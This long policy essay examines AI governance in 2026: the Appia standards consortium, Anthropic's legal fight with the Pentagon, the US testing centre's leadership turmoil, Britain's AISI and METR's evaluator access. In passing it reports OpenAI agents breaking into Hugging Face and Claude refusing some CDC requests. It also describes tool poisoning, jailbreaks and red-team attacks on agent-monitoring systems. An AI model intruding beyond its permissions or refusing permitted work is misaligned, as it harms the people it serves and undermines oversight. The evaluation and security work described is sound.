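On June 17, 2026, the Linux Foundation launched the Appia Foundation, which takes a similar approach to checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. It aims to turn international standards into criteria that third parties can use to assess these systems. The 13 initial members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Siemens, Ericsson and Mastercard, but not Anthropic. Linux Foundation (2026) says the members support the new body but doesn't give its budget or fees.

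Appia plans two layers of specifications, one for what a system has to do and one for how to assess it. A company would be assessed only on the parts it is responsible for. Suppose a bank buys a tool for screening loan applications that runs on another company's AI model. The model's developer would show once that the model meets the relevant criteria. The toolmaker could then reuse that evidence and would only have to provide evidence for the rest of the tool.

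Appia launched with a white paper, and the announcement mentions no finished specification. *Google, Microsoft offer specs to help you prove your AI is behaving* reports Appia as saying that its criteria are not standards, which only recognised international bodies set, but that some may become standards in time. Appia also wants academics and governments to join so that it can set up an advisory board.

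For now, the consortium's members are companies with different interests in the result. Nemko sells AI assessments and would benefit from demand for them. *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (Dawson, 2026) describes Armilla as the consortium's first insurer. Armilla needs criteria that help it price risk, and it has reason to want accurate tests because it could lose money if a system passes them and then fails.

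OpenAI gives its reasons in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The company calls third-party checks against standards a "critical missing trust layer", and wants institutions in different countries to be able to rely on one another's assessments. OpenAI would also benefit directly, since a company with many customers spends less if it can prove something once instead of for each customer and country.

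OpenAI also differs somewhat from the Linux Foundation on where the criteria should come from. The foundation says that Appia will build on international standards and established frameworks, while Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, hopes it will "translate emerging frontier AI practices into open specifications". OpenAI says that it bases its management of the most serious risks on its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and that Appia's work is to make such practices compatible across organisations and countries. A lab's practice could therefore become an Appia criterion and later a formal standard. OpenAI can also support it at the formal stage, because it now takes part in SC 42, the international committee on AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had described OpenAI as largely absent from formal standards work.

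### Why a safety rule is harder to hand over

MCP is largely self-enforcing. A company that stops following it loses access to other companies' tools, and a server that implements it incorrectly may fail to connect. A lab that relaxes a safety test, by contrast, saves money and may release its model sooner, and its customers may never notice. So although MCP has worked without an enforcer, a safety rule needs someone to check compliance and penalize violations.

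The right to copy and change a standard also works differently for safety rules than for technical standards. If Anthropic's engineers used their veto over a technical standard to favour Claude, rivals could take the open code and develop their own version. That would be inconvenient for everyone, but the threat gives the engineers a reason to be fair. With a safety rule, the same right is a problem because a lab that dislikes a threshold can choose a more lenient one, as labs can already do in their own safety frameworks. To prevent this, someone has to impose one threshold on all the labs, and then it matters much more whether the threshold's author chose a level that its own models could easily meet.

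MCP has run into this difficulty over security. Under the protocol, a server can label its tools, for example as read-only or as able to destroy data. The server supplies these labels itself, so a malicious one could label its tools falsely. By March 2026 contributors had made five proposals for further labels, and a post on the project's blog discussed what such labels could and could not do.

In 2025, Microsoft decided to require checks on servers rather than rely on their descriptions of themselves. Before a server could appear in the Windows 11 registry, its developer had to sign the code and have the server's interfaces tested for security, according to CRN's *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025). These conditions were meant to prevent attacks such as tool poisoning, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Microsoft could impose them because it controls the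 registry, whether or not developers regarded it as neutral.

A foundation could still be useful for the parts of safety work where every company benefits from shared methods. Common formats for test results would save developers and assessors effort, and even competitors could agree on them. A foundation is less suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable. Under the Agentic AI Foundation's fee structure, the companies that a strict limit would burden would have most of the votes, and a nonprofit speaking for the public would have none. That is tolerable for a protocol because the voting companies also suffer if the protocol works badly.

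The Linux Foundation says business customers already ask for evidence of trustworthy AI in contracts, so Appia's criteria could spread without a law. Customers will mostly ask about harms that could affect their own business, such as a loan tool that discriminates. They have less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, so a government would probably still have to require a strict standard for that risk.

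## The US government's refusal of Anthropic's limits on military use

The US military also buys AI from the labs, and in 2026 it refused to let Anthropic restrict how it used the company's model, Claude. Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The government replied that a supplier has no right to set such limits. Anthropic's limits were contract terms rather than an industry standard, but the dispute tested how much a lab's judgement about safety counts when a government disagrees.

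### How a contract dispute became a blacklisting

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the military had its own version, Claude Gov, whose terms were looser than those of the commercial version. The military could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but the two bans applied throughout. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not see these terms as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

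That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of what is now called the Department of War, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security by declaring it a supply-chain risk, or treat it as essential by using the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

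Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and on March 9 the company challenged the designations in two courts.

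### The government's case

The government's central argument was that a company that forbids a lawful military use of its AI replaces the judgement of elected officials with its own. Congress writes the laws on surveillance and weapons, and the president commands the armed forces. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution, and Hegseth wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the future of the armed forces.

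Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, added a practical argument in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic wanted a role in approving military operations, which would put those operations at risk. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

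The memo also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government stopped defending this claim in the California case, where Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the military has it. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. The government still argued that nobody can fully inspect an AI model, so a company it did not trust might secretly train a future version to follow the company's own moral views.

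The government could cite one case in which Claude's built-in restrictions had hindered an agency. In 2025, the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no evidence that anyone at the agency suspected malice.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It claimed the right to refuse to supply Claude for two uses and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Turning down a job does not veto it if the customer can hire someone else. This argument is weaker if no other supplier is as good, and Hegseth's threat to compel the company suggests he thought Claude would be hard to replace.

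Anthropic had somewhat different reasons for the two limits. It opposed using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because training and testing had convinced it that Claude was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could be grave. Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. A lab has a strong claim to know this about its own models, and better models might one day remove the objection.

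The surveillance limit rested partly on a similar worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic also believed that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. That is a judgement about what the law should be, and expertise in building models gives a company no special right to make that judgement for the country. The government's democratic argument is therefore stronger against this limit than against the weapons limit.

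### Two laws and two rulings

The courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion of a system | Sabotage, malicious additions, taking data or other manipulation of a product |
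| First ruling in 2026 | March 26: blocked the government's measures temporarily | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling in 2026 | August 27: found the designation unlawful | September 25: upheld the designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had penalized it without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin answered that the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years and had raised a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote that they were "very close".

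Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and Anthropic did not dispute this. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation because it did not want judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the law's sense, when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation.

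Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its limits does not pose the kind of risk that justifies blacklisting under the law (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The objection has some force for AI, since the other labs also train their models to refuse some requests.

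On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

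Anthropic's many supporters in the D.C. case included former service secretaries, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists only one outside brief for the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Supporting Anthropic in court did not necessarily mean endorsing its limits. The trade associations told the California court that their members feared the government could treat them as it had treated Anthropic, without any findings or process.

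### Accusations of bias

The government's leaders objected to a supplier's veto and also accused Anthropic of political bias, though the first objection did not depend on the second. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth mocked its "effective altruism", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many followers in AI safety. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits.

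In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had already accused Anthropic of seeking financial advantage through regulation, writing on X that it was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of where AI was heading.

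Amodei replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that the company had supported the exemption for smaller developers in California's SB 53. He also denied that Claude was unusually politically biased, citing a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim about small start-ups, though a developer that grows past the threshold would still face the costs. Anthropic did try to influence SB 53, but Carpenter and Moss's test would also require Sacks to show that the company intentionally moved the law away from the public interest.

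The Pentagon dispute doesn't fit well with Sacks's theory that Anthropic uses safety as a cover for profit. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone, and it could have avoided at least the immediate threat by signing. A company might still expect a principled stand to help it attract other customers or recruits, but this was an expensive way to seek commercial advantage. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of putting ideology first, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's charge.

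### What other labs accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of February 27, hours after Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. These stated principles look much like Anthropic's, but the contract language OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and ruled out autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Press reports in February said xAI had also accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work.

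The difference affects who decides the limits more than what the military may initially do. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons, OpenAI's limit would relax with it, whereas Anthropic's ban would remain until Anthropic agreed to change it. OpenAI also said it kept control of its safety systems, which Amodei dismissed in the leaked memo as "safety theater". If OpenAI does control them, it too can build restrictions into its models, the conduct that the D.C. Circuit said could make Claude a risk.

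### The June export controls

In June 2026 the government acted against Anthropic for a different reason. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a Thursday to raise concerns that users could "jailbreak" Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, meaning bypass their safeguards. By Friday night the government had imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, according to Axios' *They screwed us*.

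As further evidence, the White House said that Anthropic had earlier given Mythos access to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Someone close to Anthropic told Axios that this involved a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn the access without being threatened with export controls.

The two sides also disagreed about the jailbreak. An administration official said Anthropic had released the model despite knowing about the danger, and another source said the company had at first refused to treat it as a real issue. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and a source close to the company denied it had refused to fix the problem.

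An outsider can't easily tell who was right, because the government and the industry had not agreed on how severe a jailbreak must be to justify action. One source in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* said a standard for measuring severity might have prevented the controls. Trump had earlier scrapped a Biden-era requirement that companies share safety test results with the government, including results from tests of whether users could get around a model's safeguards.

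A White House official said the episode had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. But some of the officials' complaints were about manners and politics rather than security. They objected that Anthropic had publicly dismissed Amazon's report and enlisted a cybersecurity expert they considered a "radical Democrat". One source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might be enough.

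By September the relationship had improved. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown had held several conversations with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and at a G20 meeting on September 2 he praised a post by Trump about data centres. Asked that week whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic" (Axios, *Lutnick*), and explained that the company had "done what we asked". The Pentagon did not reconcile with Anthropic. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling later that month, Hegseth posted that the court had confirmed Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

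### Would a neutral lab have kept its limits?

A lab the administration saw as politically neutral would probably have lost its limits too. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier, and in private he objected to the veto while calling Anthropic's concerns understandable. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation even though it assumed the company meant well. Michael's March 4 email also suggests that the Pentagon would still have signed a contract with Anthropic if the two had agreed on the wording, so political hostility alone does not explain why they had no deal.

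Perceived partiality better explains the severity of the punishment. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys from someone else. The government instead tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and every military contractor, and its leaders justified this by attacking the company's ideology. Lin concluded that they wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. A lab with a less political reputation might only have lost the contract, although we can't be sure because no such lab refused the Pentagon's terms.

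Anthropic's expertise gave it some protection, but not the authority it wanted. In April, while the designations were still in dispute, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to deploy it. Their interest in the model did not mean they accepted the company's right to restrict military use. Congress could impose the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons by law, and "all lawful uses" would then exclude the prohibited uses, whichever lab supplied the model.

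## The US federal testing centre and its disputed leadership

The government had its own experts to assess the jailbreak behind the June export controls on Anthropic's models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, does not sell AI models, and it seems to have tested Anthropic's model shortly before the company took it offline. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

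This is awkward for the expertise explanation, which predicts that officials will turn to a competent public tester once they have one.

### What CAISI can and cannot do

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

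NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's latest name, describes the centre as the industry's main point of contact in the government. The centre leads unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, and helps companies develop voluntary standards. It has also examined foreign models. NIST's list of the centre's work includes an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

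CAISI sees unreleased models only because companies agree to show them. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. These cover pre-release evaluations and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

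The new agreements also cover testing after release, and a company may supply a version of its model with some or all of the safeguards removed (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). Without such a version, a tester may learn only that the model refuses to help with a cyberattack. The model might still be able to carry one out if somebody got around the refusal.

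No law obliges a lab to cooperate with CAISI or act on its findings, and other federal agencies are also free to ignore them. The government funds CAISI, so it is fairly independent of the labs for money, but it depends on their goodwill for access to their models.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI. He had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court. Within days he no longer held the post.

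According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, but says only that some officials thought the feud with Anthropic was the reason.

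The Commerce Department gave a different account. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in another direction. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership.

These accounts conflict on who made the decision and perhaps on whether Burns had properly started. They may not conflict on the motive, because the department did not explain why it preferred Fall. The timing makes the press account plausible, but that account relies on people describing what others in the administration thought, and the government has not confirmed it.

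If the press account is right, there would have been an ordinary reason for concern, since Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. But he had also worked for OpenAI, and none of these reports mentions an objection to that. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer counts him among the centre's strengths. The comparison is imperfect because Christiano did not run the centre, but it suggests that the White House objected more to Burns's association with one company than to lab experience in general.

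Fall also left quickly, resigning on July 20, three months after his appointment. A Commerce official told Axios that the post had always been temporary, although the department had introduced him in April as the "next Director" without mentioning a time limit. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head "in the coming weeks" (Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*) but had not done so by November 8.

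Representative Ro Khanna asked Lutnick in August to justify both departures. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he wrote at one point that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. But the Axios report he cites describes Fall's departure as a resignation, and there is little public evidence that anyone forced Fall out.

### Testing the labs without hiring from them

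Whoever leads CAISI will face the problem that Burns's appointment raised. Many of the people who can test a frontier model learned to do so at the companies CAISI has to examine. They may still own shares in a former employer, hope to return to it, or have adopted its views about which dangers matter. If CAISI refused to hire any of them, it would probably have to rely more on the labs to explain their own models.

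The simplest remedy is recusal, in which an official stays out of decisions about a former employer. This is easy enough for a junior tester, who can work on another company's model, but harder for a director. Burns would have had to stand aside from matters involving Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the five companies with testing agreements, and from any comparison of their models with others. Someone else would have had to make those decisions, and at CAISI the obvious person might have been Christiano, who also came from OpenAI.

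Officials can also sell their shares, which removes a direct financial reason to favour a company. But shares in a private lab can be difficult to sell quickly, and an early employee might have to give up a large expected gain for a government salary. Selling shares also doesn't remove the hope of a future job.

A cooling-off period can address that hope by making officials wait before they join a company they have tested, and a similar rule can make lab employees wait before they join the government. These rules have serious drawbacks in a field that moves this fast. After a year or two away from the labs, a new tester's knowledge may be out of date, and a rule against going back may deter good candidates from ever leaving the labs.

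Public laboratories would offer another way to learn the work, because researchers could train and test large models there without first taking a company's money. The Energy Department might be a good place for one because it has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, as Transformer notes. But building the expertise would take years, and matching the companies' computing power would cost far more than CAISI now receives. Researchers would still need access to the companies' unreleased models.

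It isn't clear that any of these remedies would have saved Burns's job, since they are meant to reduce financial interest or loyalty to an employer. If the White House wanted nobody associated with Anthropic, he could still have been unacceptable after selling all his shares and recusing himself from every Anthropic case.

### The June order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order asking labs to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after the White House invited leading AI executives to the signing (Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026)).

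The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order set the period at 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies first design classified tests of what a model can do in cyberattacks and set a threshold. The NSA's director then decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models", as Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains. A developer may ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together.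 They include operators of critical infrastructure, who can use their access to strengthen their defences.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the order cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence or permit. But Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and more scrutiny from security officials. The export controls on Anthropic later that month gave other labs good reason to take that possibility seriously.

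The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that Trump included NIST among the agencies that had to design the voluntary framework within 60 days, so CAISI was not shut out. But the most important decision, which models to cover, went to an intelligence agency, and some officials complained that the order created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

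### The halt to public reports

About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. According to the article, the White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued testing models internally.

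OpenAI defended the centre. It had called for CAISI to get more money and responsibilities, and it discussed the centre's importance with the administration. That support is some evidence of CAISI's competence, since OpenAI had worked with it for years. It is weaker evidence of CAISI's neutrality, because OpenAI had reason to prefer a civilian body, which could not block a release, over security officials, who might delay one.

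The halt was partial. In July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Part of Khanna's complaint was that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under Trump's own AI plan it was supposed to research the subject and publish where appropriate.

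A critical report on a Chinese model does not show that CAISI is still independent enough to publish one on an American model. The administration wants American companies to succeed, and criticism of their models might embarrass it.

The administration finished the testing framework by the start of August, roughly on schedule, and kept it confidential. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but the public could not check what Astra had been required to do. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, asked the White House to release the framework.

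It is reasonable to keep some of this secret, because a published test of cyberattack skills could give attackers ideas, and a developer could train its model on the questions. Those reasons apply much less to the names of the participants or to the general standard a model has to meet. If people accept rules because they can see how officials made them and can object to them, the framework gives them very little reason to accept its rules.

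### Closer to the White House

The centre got another new name that autumn, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and an executive order directed agencies to use his term in official documents, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). NIST last updated its general AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on September 30, so the change probably happened around then.

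A change in who supervised the staff mattered more. On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made, as trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports a senior Commerce official's claim that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, the White House did not simply take the centre from an unwilling department.

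The arrangement may have been less formal than that plan suggests. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The agency's article, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, describes critics' fear that the administration might change or suppress findings to please the tech industry, though nobody in it says this has happened.

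Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thought such appointments would turn model safety into a national security matter, handled in secret, and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. If that happened, the centre could lose the trust of people who care about those subjects, even if all its cyber tests were accurate.

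Others told the Associated Press that being near the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. They have a point, because in June, when the centre was further from the president, it had the technical knowledge but little say in the decision on Anthropic's models. An independent testing body may do little to protect anyone if nobody powerful listens to it. But the officials who could act on the centre's results may also have reasons to want particular results.

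Informal control makes this harder to judge, because outsiders can't easily tell who approved or delayed a report. Such control can also change quickly. On November 19 Axios reported that Cairncross was leaving. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. The report doesn't connect his departure with CAISSI, but one of the two officials reportedly chosen to supervise its leaders left within six weeks of the plan becoming public.

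Congress could make the centre more stable by writing its duties into law. In late June, a House committee considered a bill to do this, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that a House spending rule then allowed, and order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Transformer reports that some lawmakers had discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, State or War, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and might neglect safety.

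Each move would replace one of the centre's ties with another. The War Department, for example, knows about military uses of AI, but it was in court against Anthropic, one of the companies the centre tests. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish. To protect its findings as well, Congress would probably need to require their publication and limit the reasons for removing a director. Those rules would make it somewhat harder to keep information secret and to remove a bad director.

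### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, does much of the same work with more money and people. It cannot compel a lab to do anything either.

| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million in 2026 from a two-year loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISSI's |
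| Vulnerabilities credited to it in the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
| Place in government | Commerce Department, with recent White House supervision | The government's main office for frontier AI, working with the National Cyber Security Centre |

The British funding figure is an estimate from two comparisons. The Associated Press says CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart. Transformer includes the loan and says AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI.

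The large difference in credited vulnerabilities may overstate the difference in skill. The companies wrote those reports and chose what to include, and the American centre may have found problems that security officials did not want published. A larger staff would also be expected to find more.

AISI is close to politicians and the security services. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director. Transformer treats these ties as a source of influence, so closeness to government doesn't have to ruin a testing body's reputation. At the US centre, that closeness came with a director's abrupt removal and a halt to public reports, which gave critics specific reasons to suspect interference.

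AISI's weakness is its access to the most capable models, which come mainly from American companies. In September 2026 it did not get access to several of them. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on September 1. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had received the model, so the company had not singled out his institute.

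Three weeks later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their latest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

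AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the policy may mean waiting for the Americans to finish rather than a permanent ban. Even a short wait could leave the institute no time to find a flaw before the public gets the model. The official objected that AISI is foreign, not that it is biased or incompetent, so a better reputation for neutrality or skill would not have answered the objection.

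## METR and the dispute over independent evaluators

A few weeks after the reported American request to keep new models from Britain's AISI, Anthropic gave six outsiders from METR nearly the same access as its own staff. METR is the nonprofit whose ideas lay behind the first safety frameworks. It cannot order a lab to do anything, and its critics say it is too close to Anthropic to judge the company fairly.

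METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, then led by Paul Christiano, who later joined CAISI. It became a separate organisation in 2023 under Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), its best-known measure is the length of tasks an AI agent can complete alone, expressed as the time they would take a human. METR also reviews the labs' risk reports and looks for weaknesses in their safeguards. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, METR reported that March.

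Most of this work needs a lab's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and several OpenAI models as partnerships with the developers, while METR tested the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without any company's involvement. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)).

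Such access was usually limited. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate. They had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted were much less reliable than human researchers.

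### Amodei's proposal

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called on the industry to slow the progress of its models. As a first step, he wanted every frontier lab to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting access close to an employee's, and he named METR as an example. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models and their training processes were safe. Without such checks, a lab could not verify that its rivals had slowed down.

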